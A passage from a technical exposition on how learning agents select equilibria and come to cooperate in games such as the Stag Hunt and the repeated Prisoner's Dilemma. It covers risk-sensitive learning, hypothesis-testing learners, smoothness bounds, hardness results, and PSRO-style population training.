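These hunters compare average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, changed only that part. Their agents value a random payoff R at (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)], where E stands for the average. For β close to zero, this is roughly the average payoff plus β/2 times the variance, so agents are risk-seeking when β is positive and risk-averse when it is negative.

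Against a partner who picks either move with equal probability, stag yields 4 or 0, and hare yields 2 or 3. Stag has a lower average but a much higher variance (4 against 0.25), so a mild taste for risk is enough to make it preferable. For this Stag Hunt, Mohammadi and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 0.89 at β = −1, 0.6 at β = 0 and 0.29 at β = 1. The threshold falls to one half at β ≈ 0.28. Above that value, the group needs fewer mistakes to move from hare to stag than to move back, so stag becomes the stochastically stable equilibrium.

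Mohammadi and colleagues prove the general version for a single population playing symmetric two-move coordination games. When one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case, stronger risk-seeking favours the higher-payoff one and stronger risk aversion favours the safer one. If one equilibrium has both advantages, the population selects it regardless of the players' attitude to risk. They extend the result to games with more than two moves, for large populations with sufficiently strong attitudes to risk.

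Risk-seeking can lower an agent's payoff when its partners did not learn the same way. At β = 1, an agent hunts stag even if it expects only 30 per cent of its partners to join in. Its average payoff is then 1.2, compared with 2.7 for hunting hare. Risk-seeking also does not help in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection has the higher payoff against either move, so an agent prefers it whatever its attitude to risk.

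### Learners that explore when they are dissatisfied

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, propose a learning process in which players test their beliefs about each other and are less inclined to change them when they are doing well.

1. Each player holds a belief about how often every other player makes each move. The player then mostly picks the best reply to that belief, with a little randomness.
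2. All players keep their strategies fixed for a long period and record everyone's moves.
3. At the end of the period, each player decides at random whether to test its belief. A player that runs the test compares the recorded frequencies with its belief and rejects the belief if the gap is too large to be sampling error plus a small tolerance.
4. A player that rejects its belief draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes the test may still draw a new one, with probability ξ^f(U). Here ξ is a number between 0 and 1, U is the payoff that the player expects, and f is an increasing function.

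Because ξ is below 1, players explore less often when they expect a higher payoff. With ξ = 0.1 and f(U) = U, a player whose belief has passed the test explores with probability 1/1,000 if it expects a payoff of 3 and 1/10,000 if it expects 4. Hunters at the hare equilibrium are therefore ten times as likely to explore as hunters at the stag equilibrium, and this ratio grows without limit as ξ approaches zero.

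If every player's belief is accurate, the players' strategies form an approximate equilibrium, which lasts until someone explores. The least satisfied player is by far the most likely to explore. Its new behaviour can contradict the others' beliefs, so they reject those beliefs too, and everyone draws new ones until the beliefs are accurate again. Yang and Wu prove that, as ξ goes to zero, the players spend almost all their time at the approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest f(U) among the players. If all players have the same f, these are the equilibria that are best for the worst-off player.

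In the Stag Hunt above, the worst-off player gets 4 at the stag equilibrium and 3 at the hare equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, both players hunt stag with probability 0.6 and each gets 2.4. Yang and Wu's process therefore selects stag, while best-reply learning with rare mistakes selects hare.

The result need not maximise welfare. The process selects an equilibrium with payoffs of 2 and 2 over one with payoffs of 10 and 1, although the total is 4 instead of 11. The rule also depends only on the players' payoffs, so if the players are sellers, the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off seller may be bad for customers.

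A player can also influence which equilibrium the process selects by being harder to satisfy. Yang and Wu show this in the battle of the sexes, where the opera gives the first player 2 and the second player 1, and the football gives them 1 and 2. If both players use f(U) = U, the process spends its time at both of these outcomes. If the second player uses U − 0.1 instead, the lower of the two players' values is 0.9 at the opera and 1 at the football, so the process selects the football, which the second player prefers. The first player could respond by using U − 0.2, which would make the process select the opera. If players may choose their own f, each therefore has a reason to appear less satisfied than the other.

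Yang and Wu's proof rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the randomness in the replies and the tolerance of the test are small, and the grid of possible beliefs is fine. For an approximation error of 0.1 in the Stag Hunt above, their sufficient conditions amount to a tolerance of about 0.0001 and a grid with more than 20 million steps. The second, which Yang and Wu consider mild, is that every player can always adopt a wrong belief about the others that leads it to behave in a way they do not expect. All players must also follow the process, see each other's moves and have some chance of drawing any belief. The theorem covers every finite game, whereas earlier results on efficient selection, according to Yang and Wu, needed two players, a special payoff structure or an equilibrium without randomisation. The theorem does not bound how long the players take to reach the selected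 equilibrium.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

Another approach is to accept whichever equilibrium learning finds and measure how bad it can be. The price of anarchy is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the highest welfare possible in the game, so lower is worse. In the Stag Hunt above, the worst equilibrium is the one where players randomize. Its total welfare is 4.8 out of a possible 8, so the price of anarchy is 0.6. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the price of anarchy is 0.

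Tim Roughgarden's smoothness argument gives a lower bound on this ratio. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) set it out as follows in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*. Let x be any set of strategies, one for each player, with welfare W(x), and let x* be a set with the highest possible welfare, OPT. Each player would get some payoff by switching alone to its strategy in x* while the others kept theirs in x. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth, for some λ > 0 and μ > −1, if these payoffs add up to at least λ·OPT − μ·W(x) for every x.

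At a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching, so W(x) is at least as large as the sum. This means W(x) ≥ λ·OPT − μ·W(x), and rearranging gives W(x) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · OPT.

The same bound applies to no-regret learners, even if they never settle at a Nash equilibrium. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed strategy, chosen with hindsight. A learning rule has no regret if its average regret per round goes to zero whatever the other players do. A player using such a rule does at least as well in the long run as it would have done by always playing its part of x*. Summing over the players gives the same inequality for average welfare over the rounds.

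The guarantee is useful only in games with good values of λ and μ, such as traffic games in which delays rise linearly with the number of cars. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is not smooth for any permitted values, because a player who switches alone from mutual defection to cooperation gets −1. In the Stag Hunt above, the best available values are λ = 0.75 and μ = 1, which guarantee only three eighths of the best total, though every equilibrium of that game does better.

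### When a better equilibrium is hard to find

When all players use no-regret learning rules, the frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, a weaker kind of equilibrium. Several fast learning rules achieve this, even with many players. To define these equilibria, suppose a shared device draws a joint move at random and shows each player its own part. The distribution of draws is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by switching moves after seeing its part. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring the device and always making the same move.

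Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, proved that in succinctly described games with many players, it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with higher welfare than the worst one. A succinct description is a short one from which a computer can quickly work out any player's payoff. Large games need such descriptions because a full payoff table would be too big, since even 30 players with two moves each have more than a billion joint moves. A fast method that worked in every such game would mean that P = NP, so that every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly could also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that this is true.

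Their proof turns a difficult search problem into something like a Stag Hunt. They start with a game in which it is NP-hard to tell whether any joint move has a total payoff of at least some target. They then split the total payoff of each joint move equally among the players and give every player an extra move, opting out. A player who opts out alone gets an equal share of the target, and the others get nothing. If several opt out, each gets a smaller amount, and the rest get nothing. For example, with ten players, a target of 100 and a smaller amount of 1, a player who opts out alone gets 10, and players who opt out together get 1 each.

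Everyone opting out is always an equilibrium, because a player who returns to the original game alone gets nothing. If some original joint move reaches 100, the best such move is also an equilibrium, because it pays each player at least the 10 they would get by opting out alone. If no joint move reaches 100, no equilibrium is better than everyone opting out, because each player would gain by opting out alone. Anyone who could tell whether the new game has a better equilibrium could therefore solve the original search problem.

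Barman and Ligett extend the result to correlated equilibria, approximate equilibria and potential games, which theorists usually regard as easy. The difficulty remains when the gap between the best and worst equilibria is large, and when the aim is to find an equilibrium that is Pareto-optimal or best for the worst-off player. Yang and Wu's process selects the best Nash equilibria for the worst-off player, so there is little reason to expect it to be fast in every large game. Similarly, Barman and Ligett note that nobody had proved a polynomial rate of convergence for older learning rules that eventually reach Pareto-optimal outcomes.

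These results concern the hardest games in a broad class, but some narrower classes are much easier. In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends only on its own move and a short summary of everyone's moves, such as the total quantity that firms bring to market. For these games, Barman and Ligett give a fast algorithm that finds an approximate correlated equilibrium with close to the highest welfare.

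Anagnostides and Sandholm found another favourable class of games, those in which the smoothness bound λ/(1 + μ) approaches 1 fast enough as the number of players grows. In these games, a no-regret rule called optimistic gradient descent quickly reaches a point where nearly all players are nearly best-responding. The rule adjusts each strategy on the assumption that the next round's payoffs will resemble the last round's. The bound can approach 1 in some large markets because a single player has little influence on the outcome. It equals 1 in two-player zero-sum games, so the theorem also covers the setting where self-play is best justified.

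This result requires the smoothness bound itself to be close to 1. High welfare at every equilibrium is not enough. In a three-player constant-sum game, every outcome has the same welfare, so the price of anarchy is 1, yet finding a Nash equilibrium is still hard in general.

Anagnostides and Sandholm also show that another no-regret rule, clairvoyant gradient descent, can achieve higher welfare than the smoothness bound under a general condition. This is consistent with Barman and Ligett, because the smoothness bound can be lower than the welfare of the worst equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the bound guarantees a total of 3 and the worst equilibrium gives 4.8, so learners could beat the bound and still end at the worst equilibrium.

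### Two players and a refuted hypothesis

Finding a good Nash equilibrium is hard even in a two-player game whose payoff table can be written out in full. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium with welfare above a given level. It is easier to search for a good approximate equilibrium, in which each player may earn slightly less than its best response would give. An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta tries out strategies that mix only a few moves, and we can adapt it to look for high welfare. For a fixed error and n moves per player, it takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly n raised to a multiple of log n. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but more slowly than an exponential.

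Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, argued that no algorithm could do much better. They scaled payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and considered approximate equilibria with errors of up to almost 1/8. They showed that finding one whose welfare is close to the best possible at that error takes quasi-polynomial time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn), for some fixed c above 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each.

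OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new 3-SAT algorithm's running time is only slightly less than exponential, with an exponent on the order of n log log n/√(log n). That is enough to remove the support for Deligkas and colleagues' bound. The bound may still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, refuting a hypothesis does not make its consequences false. The refutation also doesn't provide a faster way to find good equilibria. Deligkas and colleagues showed how to solve 3-SAT problems by turning them into games, which doesn't make it possible to solve games with a faster 3-SAT algorithm.

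A weaker bound of the same kind may still hold. Brunner, Demaine and Frei (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, is still plausible and supports the usual method of deriving lower bounds, though with weaker results. Separately, Deligkas and colleagues cite proofs that, when the allowed error is very small, finding a high-welfare approximate equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a small hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network.

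The refutation does not affect Barman and Ligett's theorem or the result on exact two-player equilibria. Both are NP-hardness results, so fast general methods can exist only if P = NP, which is still an open question.

When two agents fail to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the cause is how they learn rather than this hardness, since tit-for-tat is easy to write down. Two players with a small payoff table can also coordinate well despite the hardness if they can use a shared device, because linear programming finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare in time polynomial in the size of the table. A Markov game has far too many possible policies to list in a full table, but a method that trains a small population of policies can tabulate their payoffs against each other and compute the welfare-maximising correlated equilibrium of that table.

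## What training in a population changes

Self-play no longer rewards cooperation once the agent's copy has stopped responding to it. Other partners can help if some of them do respond, so it matters where they come from. Researchers use "population training" for at least four procedures:

- An agent can train against stored earlier versions of itself. The classic form is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player best-responds to the average of everything the others have played so far.
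- PSRO (policy-space response oracles) repeatedly adds best responses to a mixture of the policies it has found.
- In evolutionary selection, policies that score well become more common, those that score badly die out, and mutation supplies new ones.
- Population-based training in the narrow sense runs many learners side by side. From time to time it overwrites the weakest with copies of the strongest, and slightly changes the copies' hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. The weights in an agent's reward can be among these settings.

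### How PSRO works

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced PSRO, a general method that includes several older ones.

1. Give each player one policy, usually one that moves at random.
2. Have the policies play each other in every combination and enter the average payoffs in a table. The table describes a restricted game, in which players may choose only among the policies found so far.
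3. Pass the table to a meta-solver, which gives each policy a weight.
4. For each player, hold the other players fixed at that mixture and train a new policy to earn as much as possible against it. Because the partners no longer change, any ordinary reinforcement learning method will do.
5. Add the new policies, fill in the missing payoffs and return to step 3. Stop when no new policy earns more than the current mixture does.

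The meta-solver determines which older method PSRO reproduces. If it weights all the policies equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play. If it uses a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, PSRO becomes double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starting from rock adds paper, then scissors, and then finds the even mixture of all three, which nothing beats. Self-play can cycle through the three moves forever. Training in a population solves this cycling problem well, but it is a problem of pure competition.

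In other games, adding best responses can make everyone worse off. *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2024) gives the example of the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 1 to 5. If both name 5, they get 6 each. Starting from a population that only names 5, double oracle adds 4, because a player who names 4 against a 5 gets 7. It then adds 3, the best response to 4, and so on until the population contains all five numbers. At that point both players name 1 and get 2 each, and neither can gain by changing.

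### PSRO in the repeated dilemma

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the game has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round, so it lasts ten rounds on average. The first policy cooperates with probability 1/2 in every round, and two players who use it earn 5 each per game. Its moves don't depend on what its partner does, so cooperating with it only lowers the partner's own payoff. The best response is to always defect, which earns 10 per game.

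The restricted game now has two policies, random play and permanent defection. Defection earns 10 instead of 5 against the random policy, and 0 instead of −5 against defection. It is better in both cases, so the only equilibrium of the restricted game is for both players to always defect. PSRO then looks for a best response to permanent defection, but no policy can earn more than 0 against it, so PSRO stops at an exact equilibrium in which both players earn 0.

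A different meta-solver wouldn't help. With equal weights, the next policy would train against a partner that is random half the time and a defector the other half. Neither reacts to cooperation, so the best response is to defect whatever the weights. Past selves can help only if one of them reciprocated, which fits the finding by Piche and colleagues that stored earlier versions did not keep their language models from playing greedily.

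Permanent defection has other best responses, though. A suspicious version of tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner's last move, also earns 0 against a defector. It differs from permanent defection only in how it would respond to cooperation, which a defector never offers. Suppose this policy entered the pool, and the meta-solver gave it a fifth of the weight and defection the rest. It would then be better to cooperate for two rounds and continue only if the partner had started to cooperate. This earns 8 against suspicious tit-for-tat and −1.9 against a defector, which averages slightly more than 0. But the best-response step does not favor suspicious tit-for-tat over plain defection.

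Breaking the tie at random also fails, though narrowly. Suppose a new policy remembers only its partner's last move, defects after a defection, and picks either move with equal probability after cooperation. It is then 0.5 more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. As calculated earlier, this gap must exceed 1/(2γ), or about 0.56 at γ = 0.9, for cooperating with such a partner to yield a higher return than defecting.

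### With tit-for-tat in the pool

Now suppose someone adds ordinary tit-for-tat by hand. The table gives the row player's average payoff per game.

| | Random | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | −5 | 6 |
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4.5 | −1 | 10 |

If a share s of partners play tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and a game lasts N rounds on average, then tit-for-tat earns sN − (1 − s) and always defecting earns 2s. Tit-for-tat earns more when s is above 1/(N − 1). This threshold is 1/9 for ten rounds, the same as for grim trigger, and 1/99 for a hundred rounds.

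Evolutionary selection has the same threshold. Its standard model is the replicator dynamics, in which a policy's share grows in proportion to the share itself and to how far the policy's payoff exceeds the population average. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, point out that common reinforcement learning algorithms are formally related to this model. For tit-for-tat and permanent defection, it gives

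ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(N − 1)s − 1].

With ten rounds, a share of 12 per cent grows and a share of 10 per cent shrinks. A share of zero stays at zero because selection can spread only policies that already exist.

In this example, the main obstacle is discovering tit-for-tat rather than keeping it. Once both players use it, no policy earns more than 10 against it, so PSRO would stop there just as it stops at defection. The meta-solver still has to select the tit-for-tat equilibrium, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the enlarged table.

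Cooperation can also erode when policies earn equal payoffs. Among tit-for-tat players, a policy that always cooperates earns the same 10 as they do, so nothing prevents it from spreading. If such policies made up more than 4/9 of the population, a defector would earn more than a tit-for-tat player.

Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton addressed a different obstacle in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). Mutation can produce a reciprocator even where reciprocating brings no advantage, but the first reciprocators are rare. Ten tit-for-tat players in a population of a thousand that meets at random encounter each other less than 1 per cent of the time, and they earn less than the defectors. If they live close together and meet each other in more than 1/11 of their games, they earn more. This threshold is slightly below 1/9 because most defectors never meet a tit-for-tat player and earn 0.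 PSRO has no counterpart to such a mutation, because it adds only policies that do best against the current mixture.

### Letting a shared device choose

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) extended PSRO to games with any number of players and any mix of interests. In its method, joint PSRO (JPSRO), the meta-solver computes a correlated equilibrium of the payoff table instead of a separate mixture for each player.

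Let σ(a, b) be the probability that a shared device recommends policy a to player 1 and policy b to player 2, and let G(a, b) be player 1's payoff. Player 1 has no reason to disobey if, for every recommended a and every alternative a′,

Σ_b σ(a, b)[G(a′, b) − G(a, b)] ≤ 0.

Player 2 has matching conditions. The payoffs are known from the table, so each condition is linear in the probabilities. Linear programming can therefore find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

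Marris and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a shared signal with two drivers at a junction. Suppose each driver gets −10 for a crash, 1 for going alone, and 0 for waiting. In one Nash equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/11. They crash 1 time in 121, both wait 100 times in 121, and get 0 on average. If a traffic light instead shows green to one driver at random, with equal probability, and red to the other, each gets 0.5 on average. The driver who sees red obeys because going would cause a crash.

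Maximising welfare doesn't determine which driver waits, because a light that always lets the same driver go first has the same total payoff as the fair coin. The result also depends on the units used for each player's payoffs. Marris and colleagues therefore propose another meta-solver, the maximum Gini correlated equilibrium, which minimises the sum of the squared probabilities to spread probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. It always gives a single solution, which stays the same when a player's payoffs are rescaled.

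Spreading probability evenly can still reduce welfare a lot. Under the basic version, the drivers at the junction crash about 3 per cent of the time and both wait about 31 per cent of the time, and their average payoff is again 0. This version moves probability away from the good outcomes until a driver with a green light is indifferent between going and waiting. A stricter version maximises the advantage of obeying over disobeying, and it selects the fair coin.

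JPSRO's best-response step has two forms. In one, each player trains a single new policy against the mixture of the others' policies, and the process converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the other, each player trains a separate response for each recommendation it might receive, and the process converges to a correlated equilibrium. In both forms, the meta-solver's distribution is already an equilibrium among the policies in the pool, so if no best response improves on it, it is an equilibrium of the full game. If a best response does improve on it, that policy must be new, and a finite game has only finitely many deterministic policies to add, so the process must eventually stop.

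The theorem does not cover how good the final equilibrium will be. Marris and colleagues note that the starting policies limit which equilibria JPSRO can reach, and the repeated dilemma is an extreme case. If JPSRO starts from the random policy, even a welfare-maximising meta-solver ends at permanent defection, because the table contains no better equilibrium.

Assuming that the players have a shared device is also a strong assumption. Someone has to run it, know every player's payoffs, and send each player a private recommendation. The players also have to agree on the distribution it uses. Traffic lights meet these conditions because a public authority installs them. If two drivers trained with the fair coin met at a junction without a light, and each went half the time, they would crash one time in four and lose an average of 2.25 each.

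### Why the hardness results still apply

Barman and Ligett's hardness result doesn't prevent the linear program from being solved efficiently, as long as PSRO produces a small table. If each player has ten policies, the table has 100 entries for two players and ten billion for ten players.

With a small table, the hard part is finding the right policies to add. The program finds the best equilibrium among the policies in the pool, but a better one may need policies that aren't there yet. The best-response step looks for the policy that gives one player the highest payoff against the current mixture, not for policies that would make a better equilibrium possible. In the worst case, JPSRO needs exponential time to converge to any equilibrium.

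*Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2021) runs into the same barrier in games with so many players that each responds only to the overall distribution of behaviour. The paper gives a version of PSRO that learns equilibria in such games, but leaves open whether it could be steered towards equilibria with high welfare. Barman and Ligett's fast algorithm for aggregative games looked promising for this, but the grid it searches would grow exponentially with the number of PSRO steps.

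### How good the equilibria are in practice

Marris and colleagues tested JPSRO on small games where they could compute exact best responses. In Trade Comm, each of two players secretly receives an item, sends one message, and then proposes a trade. Both score 1 if the proposals match and 0 otherwise. Every exact coarse correlated meta-solver reached the highest possible total score, while two standard PSRO meta-solvers made no progress.

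Sheriff is a game of mixed motives in which a smuggler offers bribes to a sheriff. The best coarse correlated equilibrium gives the smuggler 13.64 and the sheriff 2, while the best correlated equilibrium gives them only 0.82 and 0. JPSRO found both equilibria. The difference is large because players in a coarse equilibrium must decide whether to follow their recommendations before seeing them, so the recommendations can include policies that a player would reject on seeing them. A meta-solver that picked at random among the welfare-maximising coarse equilibria at each step still ended at one with lower welfare than the best.

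Part of this success came from how the software broke ties. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) repeated the JPSRO experiments with a best-response solver that chooses randomly among equally good moves. The original solver always took the first such move on its list, which gave the players a hidden way to coordinate. With random tie-breaking, JPSRO still converged to an equilibrium but no longer reached the highest welfare in Sheriff or Trade Comm. The difficulty in Trade Comm resembles the one in the dilemma. If a partner ignores messages, an informative message earns no more than a meaningless one, so a best-responding player has no reason to start communicating.

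Liu and colleagues' own method, NeuPL-JPSRO, stores the whole population in one neural network and uses a short input vector to select which policy the network plays. New policies can then reuse skills such as walking or seeing instead of learning them again. The method converged in six small games, with up to 64 policies per player, but it too failed to reach the highest welfare in both Sheriff and Trade Comm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they can expect an equilibrium but cannot predict whether it will be a desirable one.

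Population training did better when the players' interests coincided. In one task, one player controlled the front legs of a simulated cheetah and another controlled the rear legs, and both earned more the faster it ran. Early in training, the rear-leg player learned to lift the front legs off the ground, which limited the harm its clumsy partner could do. Later the two learned to run together, and they ended with a higher average reward than pairs trained by self-play.

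PSRO can also stop too early, because a learner may be too weak to find a better response that exists. In capture-the-flag, Liu and colleagues trained new agents to exploit the population to check whether it had reached an equilibrium. Agents that started from scratch found no improvement after the third step, while agents that reused the population's vision and memory found improvements for two more steps.

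### Steering the search

Because ordinary best responses add the wrong policies, Wang and Wellman changed what the new policy maximises. One of their objectives is α times the player's own payoff plus (1 − α) times the partner's. Another adds a term for the product of the two payoffs. They tested both in a bargaining game where two players with private valuations take turns proposing how to divide some items. Both objectives led to equilibria with significantly higher welfare than the standard objective did, whichever meta-solver they used. The weighted sum worked best at α = 0.8, which gives the partner's payoff some weight but less than the player's own.

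These are equilibria for selfish players, because the meta-solver still uses each player's own payoffs. The altered objective affects only which policies enter the pool. Changing the pool is enough in bargaining, but probably not in the repeated dilemma. Against a permanent defector, a responder with α below 2/3 always cooperates, because the partner's gain of 2 counts for more in its objective than its own loss of 1. With α above 2/3, it always defects. Neither policy reciprocates, and permanent defection still dominates when no policy in the table depends on what its partner does.

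Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025), in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the selfish objective but use a second policy to guide the search. At each step, they build this policy to imitate behaviour with high total payoffs, then train the new best response to stay similar to it. This tended to find better equilibria than plain PSRO in a bargaining game and a social dilemma, without extra simulation. Such guidance can matter most where several responses are equally good. For example, if a policy's training partner never cooperates, the way the policy would respond to cooperation has no effect on its payoff in training.

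In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) use a meta-solver that requires sensible play even in situations the equilibrium never reaches. It produced more accurate models of complex games than ordinary Nash equilibria. But it would not rule out permanent defection, because defecting is a sensible reply in every situation if the partner will always defect.

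Other recent work aims only for speed or only for stability. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) reduces how much play is needed to train best responses. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures meta-solvers by exploitability, which is how much players could still gain by deviating. Permanent defection gets a perfect score on this measure.

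### New partners after every game

Training in a population can also vary each agent's partners without adding any policies. In *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, Merrill and McAvoy (2025) trained 50 selfish agents by gradient ascent. Each agent's strategy depended on both players' last moves. In one condition, agents kept the same partner throughout training, and in the other, they got a new random partner after each repeated game and update.

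In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the fixed pairs quickly learned to defect and kept defecting. The re-matched population also moved towards defection at first, but later recovered and ended with much higher rewards. Merrill and McAvoy found the same advantage in three other games. In one of these, a donation game where moderate generosity is best for the group and more is wasteful, the re-matched agents settled on the moderate level. The advantage remained when the agents estimated their gradients from sampled play.

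Merrill and McAvoy trace the recovery to forgiving strategies, which often cooperate after a partner has exploited them. In one run, by step 20,000, the population was dominated by strategies that punished defectors but also sometimes exploited cooperators. Two such strategies push each other towards defection when they meet, but a forgiving partner gives them an incentive to cooperate more. By step 100,000, most of the population had become more cooperative. A fixed pair is unlikely to contain a forgiving strategy when one would help, but re-matching lets a few forgiving agents influence everyone.

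This agrees with the calculation for tit-for-tat, since a larger population is more likely to contain a useful partner from the start. In the running example, about 11 per cent of random partners reciprocate strongly enough to make cooperating better than defecting at γ = 0.95. About four in five random pairs contain no such partner, while a group of 50 contains five or six on average. In Merrill and McAvoy's experiments, populations began to cooperate consistently once they had about ten or more members.

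However, the results depended heavily on the initial strategies. Very extreme strategies, which nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected in a given situation, did worst because they barely respond to the gradient. When neural networks represented the strategies, populations that started from moderately extreme strategies cooperated reliably, but those that started from uniformly random ones often failed to. Merrill and McAvoy's claim that re-matched agents "reliably converge to the optimal strategy" is therefore too strong. They also measured only the population's average reward, which doesn't show how forgiving agents would fare against a newcomer that always defects.

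Earlier studies found that pairing agents with random partners leads to defection. Merrill and McAvoy suggest several reasons, including the use of Q-learning and too little training, but the length of each encounter may be enough to explain it. In those studies, partners met for a single round, so a partner could not respond to cooperation. Merrill and McAvoy's agents played a whole repeated game with each partner before moving on.

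This also helps explain why random re-matching can work where training against past selves did not. An agent's earlier versions share a starting point, and if they all respond weakly to cooperation, training against more of them adds little. Merrill and McAvoy's agents started out different from each other, and all of them kept learning. No experiment has separated the effects of these two differences. The agents' strategies also had only a handful of adjustable numbers, so the result may not carry over to language models.

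### Selecting agents by the group's score

In population-based training in the narrow sense, the result depends on which score determines who gets copied. For example, a pair of cooperators, a pair of defectors and a mixed pair might each play the one-shot dilemma. If agents are ranked by their own scores, the defector in the mixed pair comes first with 2 and its partner comes last with −1. If they are ranked by their pair's total, the two cooperators come first with 2 and the two defectors come last with 0. Defection therefore spreads when agents are copied based on their own scores, but disappears when they are copied based on their pair's total.

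*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combined reinforcement learning with evolution. Each agent learned from the game's score plus an internal reward, which a small neural network computed from what the players had recently earned. Learning changed an agent's policy within its lifetime, while selection and mutation changed the internal reward over many generations. The agents played two games in groups of five. In one, apples grew back only if the players left some unpicked, and in the other, apples grew only if some players spent time cleaning a river.

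Selection did little to increase cooperation when each agent had its own reward network, was grouped at random and survived according to its own score. Grouping cooperative agents together worked much better, for the same reason that Axelrod and Hamilton's clusters work. Giving everyone in a group the same reward network and selecting that network by the group's total score also worked much better, even when the groups formed at random.

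Unlike random re-matching, this method needs someone who can measure the whole group's success and decide which rewards survive. A single developer can do that inside a training run, but separate developers whose agents meet later have no one in that role. A developer with that control could also write the reward down directly, which would be faster than evolving it.

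## Changing what the agents are rewarded for

The simplest remedy is to add the partner's payoff, multiplied by a weight w, to each agent's training reward. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, player 1 then maximises 2q − p + w(2p − q) instead of 2q − p. The gradient with respect to p becomes 2w − 1, so training raises the probability of cooperation once w exceeds 1/2. At w = 1/2, the 2 points that cooperating gives the partner, once weighted, offset the 1 point player 1 loses. With w = 1, each agent maximises the sum of both payoffs, the objective with which the Coins agents learned to leave each other's coins alone.

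Smaller weights can also help if the partner reacts to what the player does. The weighted cost of cooperating now is 1 − 2w. If the partner then cooperates in the next round, the player gains 2 and the partner loses 1, which the player values at 2 − w. By the same reasoning as before, cooperating pays when

a − b > (1 − 2w)/(γ(2 − w)).

At γ = 0.95, a weight of 0.25 lowers the required gap from 0.53 to 0.30. About 24 per cent of random partners have a gap of at least 0.30, compared with 11 per cent for 0.53.

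### How much weight a game needs

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, turn this threshold into a general measure. They add α times the social welfare to every player's payoff and define the game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest welfare becomes an equilibrium. Because social welfare includes the player's own payoff, this has the same effect as putting a weight of w = α/(1 + α) on the others' payoffs.

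To calculate the level, one considers each move away from the best outcome by which a single player would gain. The player's gain divided by the loss in welfare is the smallest α that removes the temptation to make that move, and the level is the largest of these ratios. In the running example, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 and lowers the welfare from 2 to 1, so the level is 1, which again means w = 1/2.

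Larger groups can need more or less concern for others, depending on the game. If a cooperative move lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises every other player's by 2, the required level falls from 1 with two players to 1/7 with five, because each move helps more people. In a public goods game where players pay into a fund that is doubled and shared equally, it rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.8 with ten, because contributors get back a smaller share of what they put in.

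The measure can make a problem look easier than it is, because it requires only that some equilibrium be optimal. The Stag Hunt has a level of 0 even though selfish learners often end up hunting hare. It can also overstate the difficulty. Apt and Schäfer show that the level is infinite in the Tragedy of the Commons, where players overuse a shared resource. If two fishers sell their catch at a price of 1 minus the total catch, their joint income is highest when the total catch is 0.5. At that point, a fisher who catches slightly more noticeably raises their own income but barely lowers the joint income, so no weight below 1 completely removes the temptation to overfish. Yet selfish fishers earn 89 per cent of the best joint income, and a weight of 1/2 raises this to 98 per cent.

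### Finding the threshold by training

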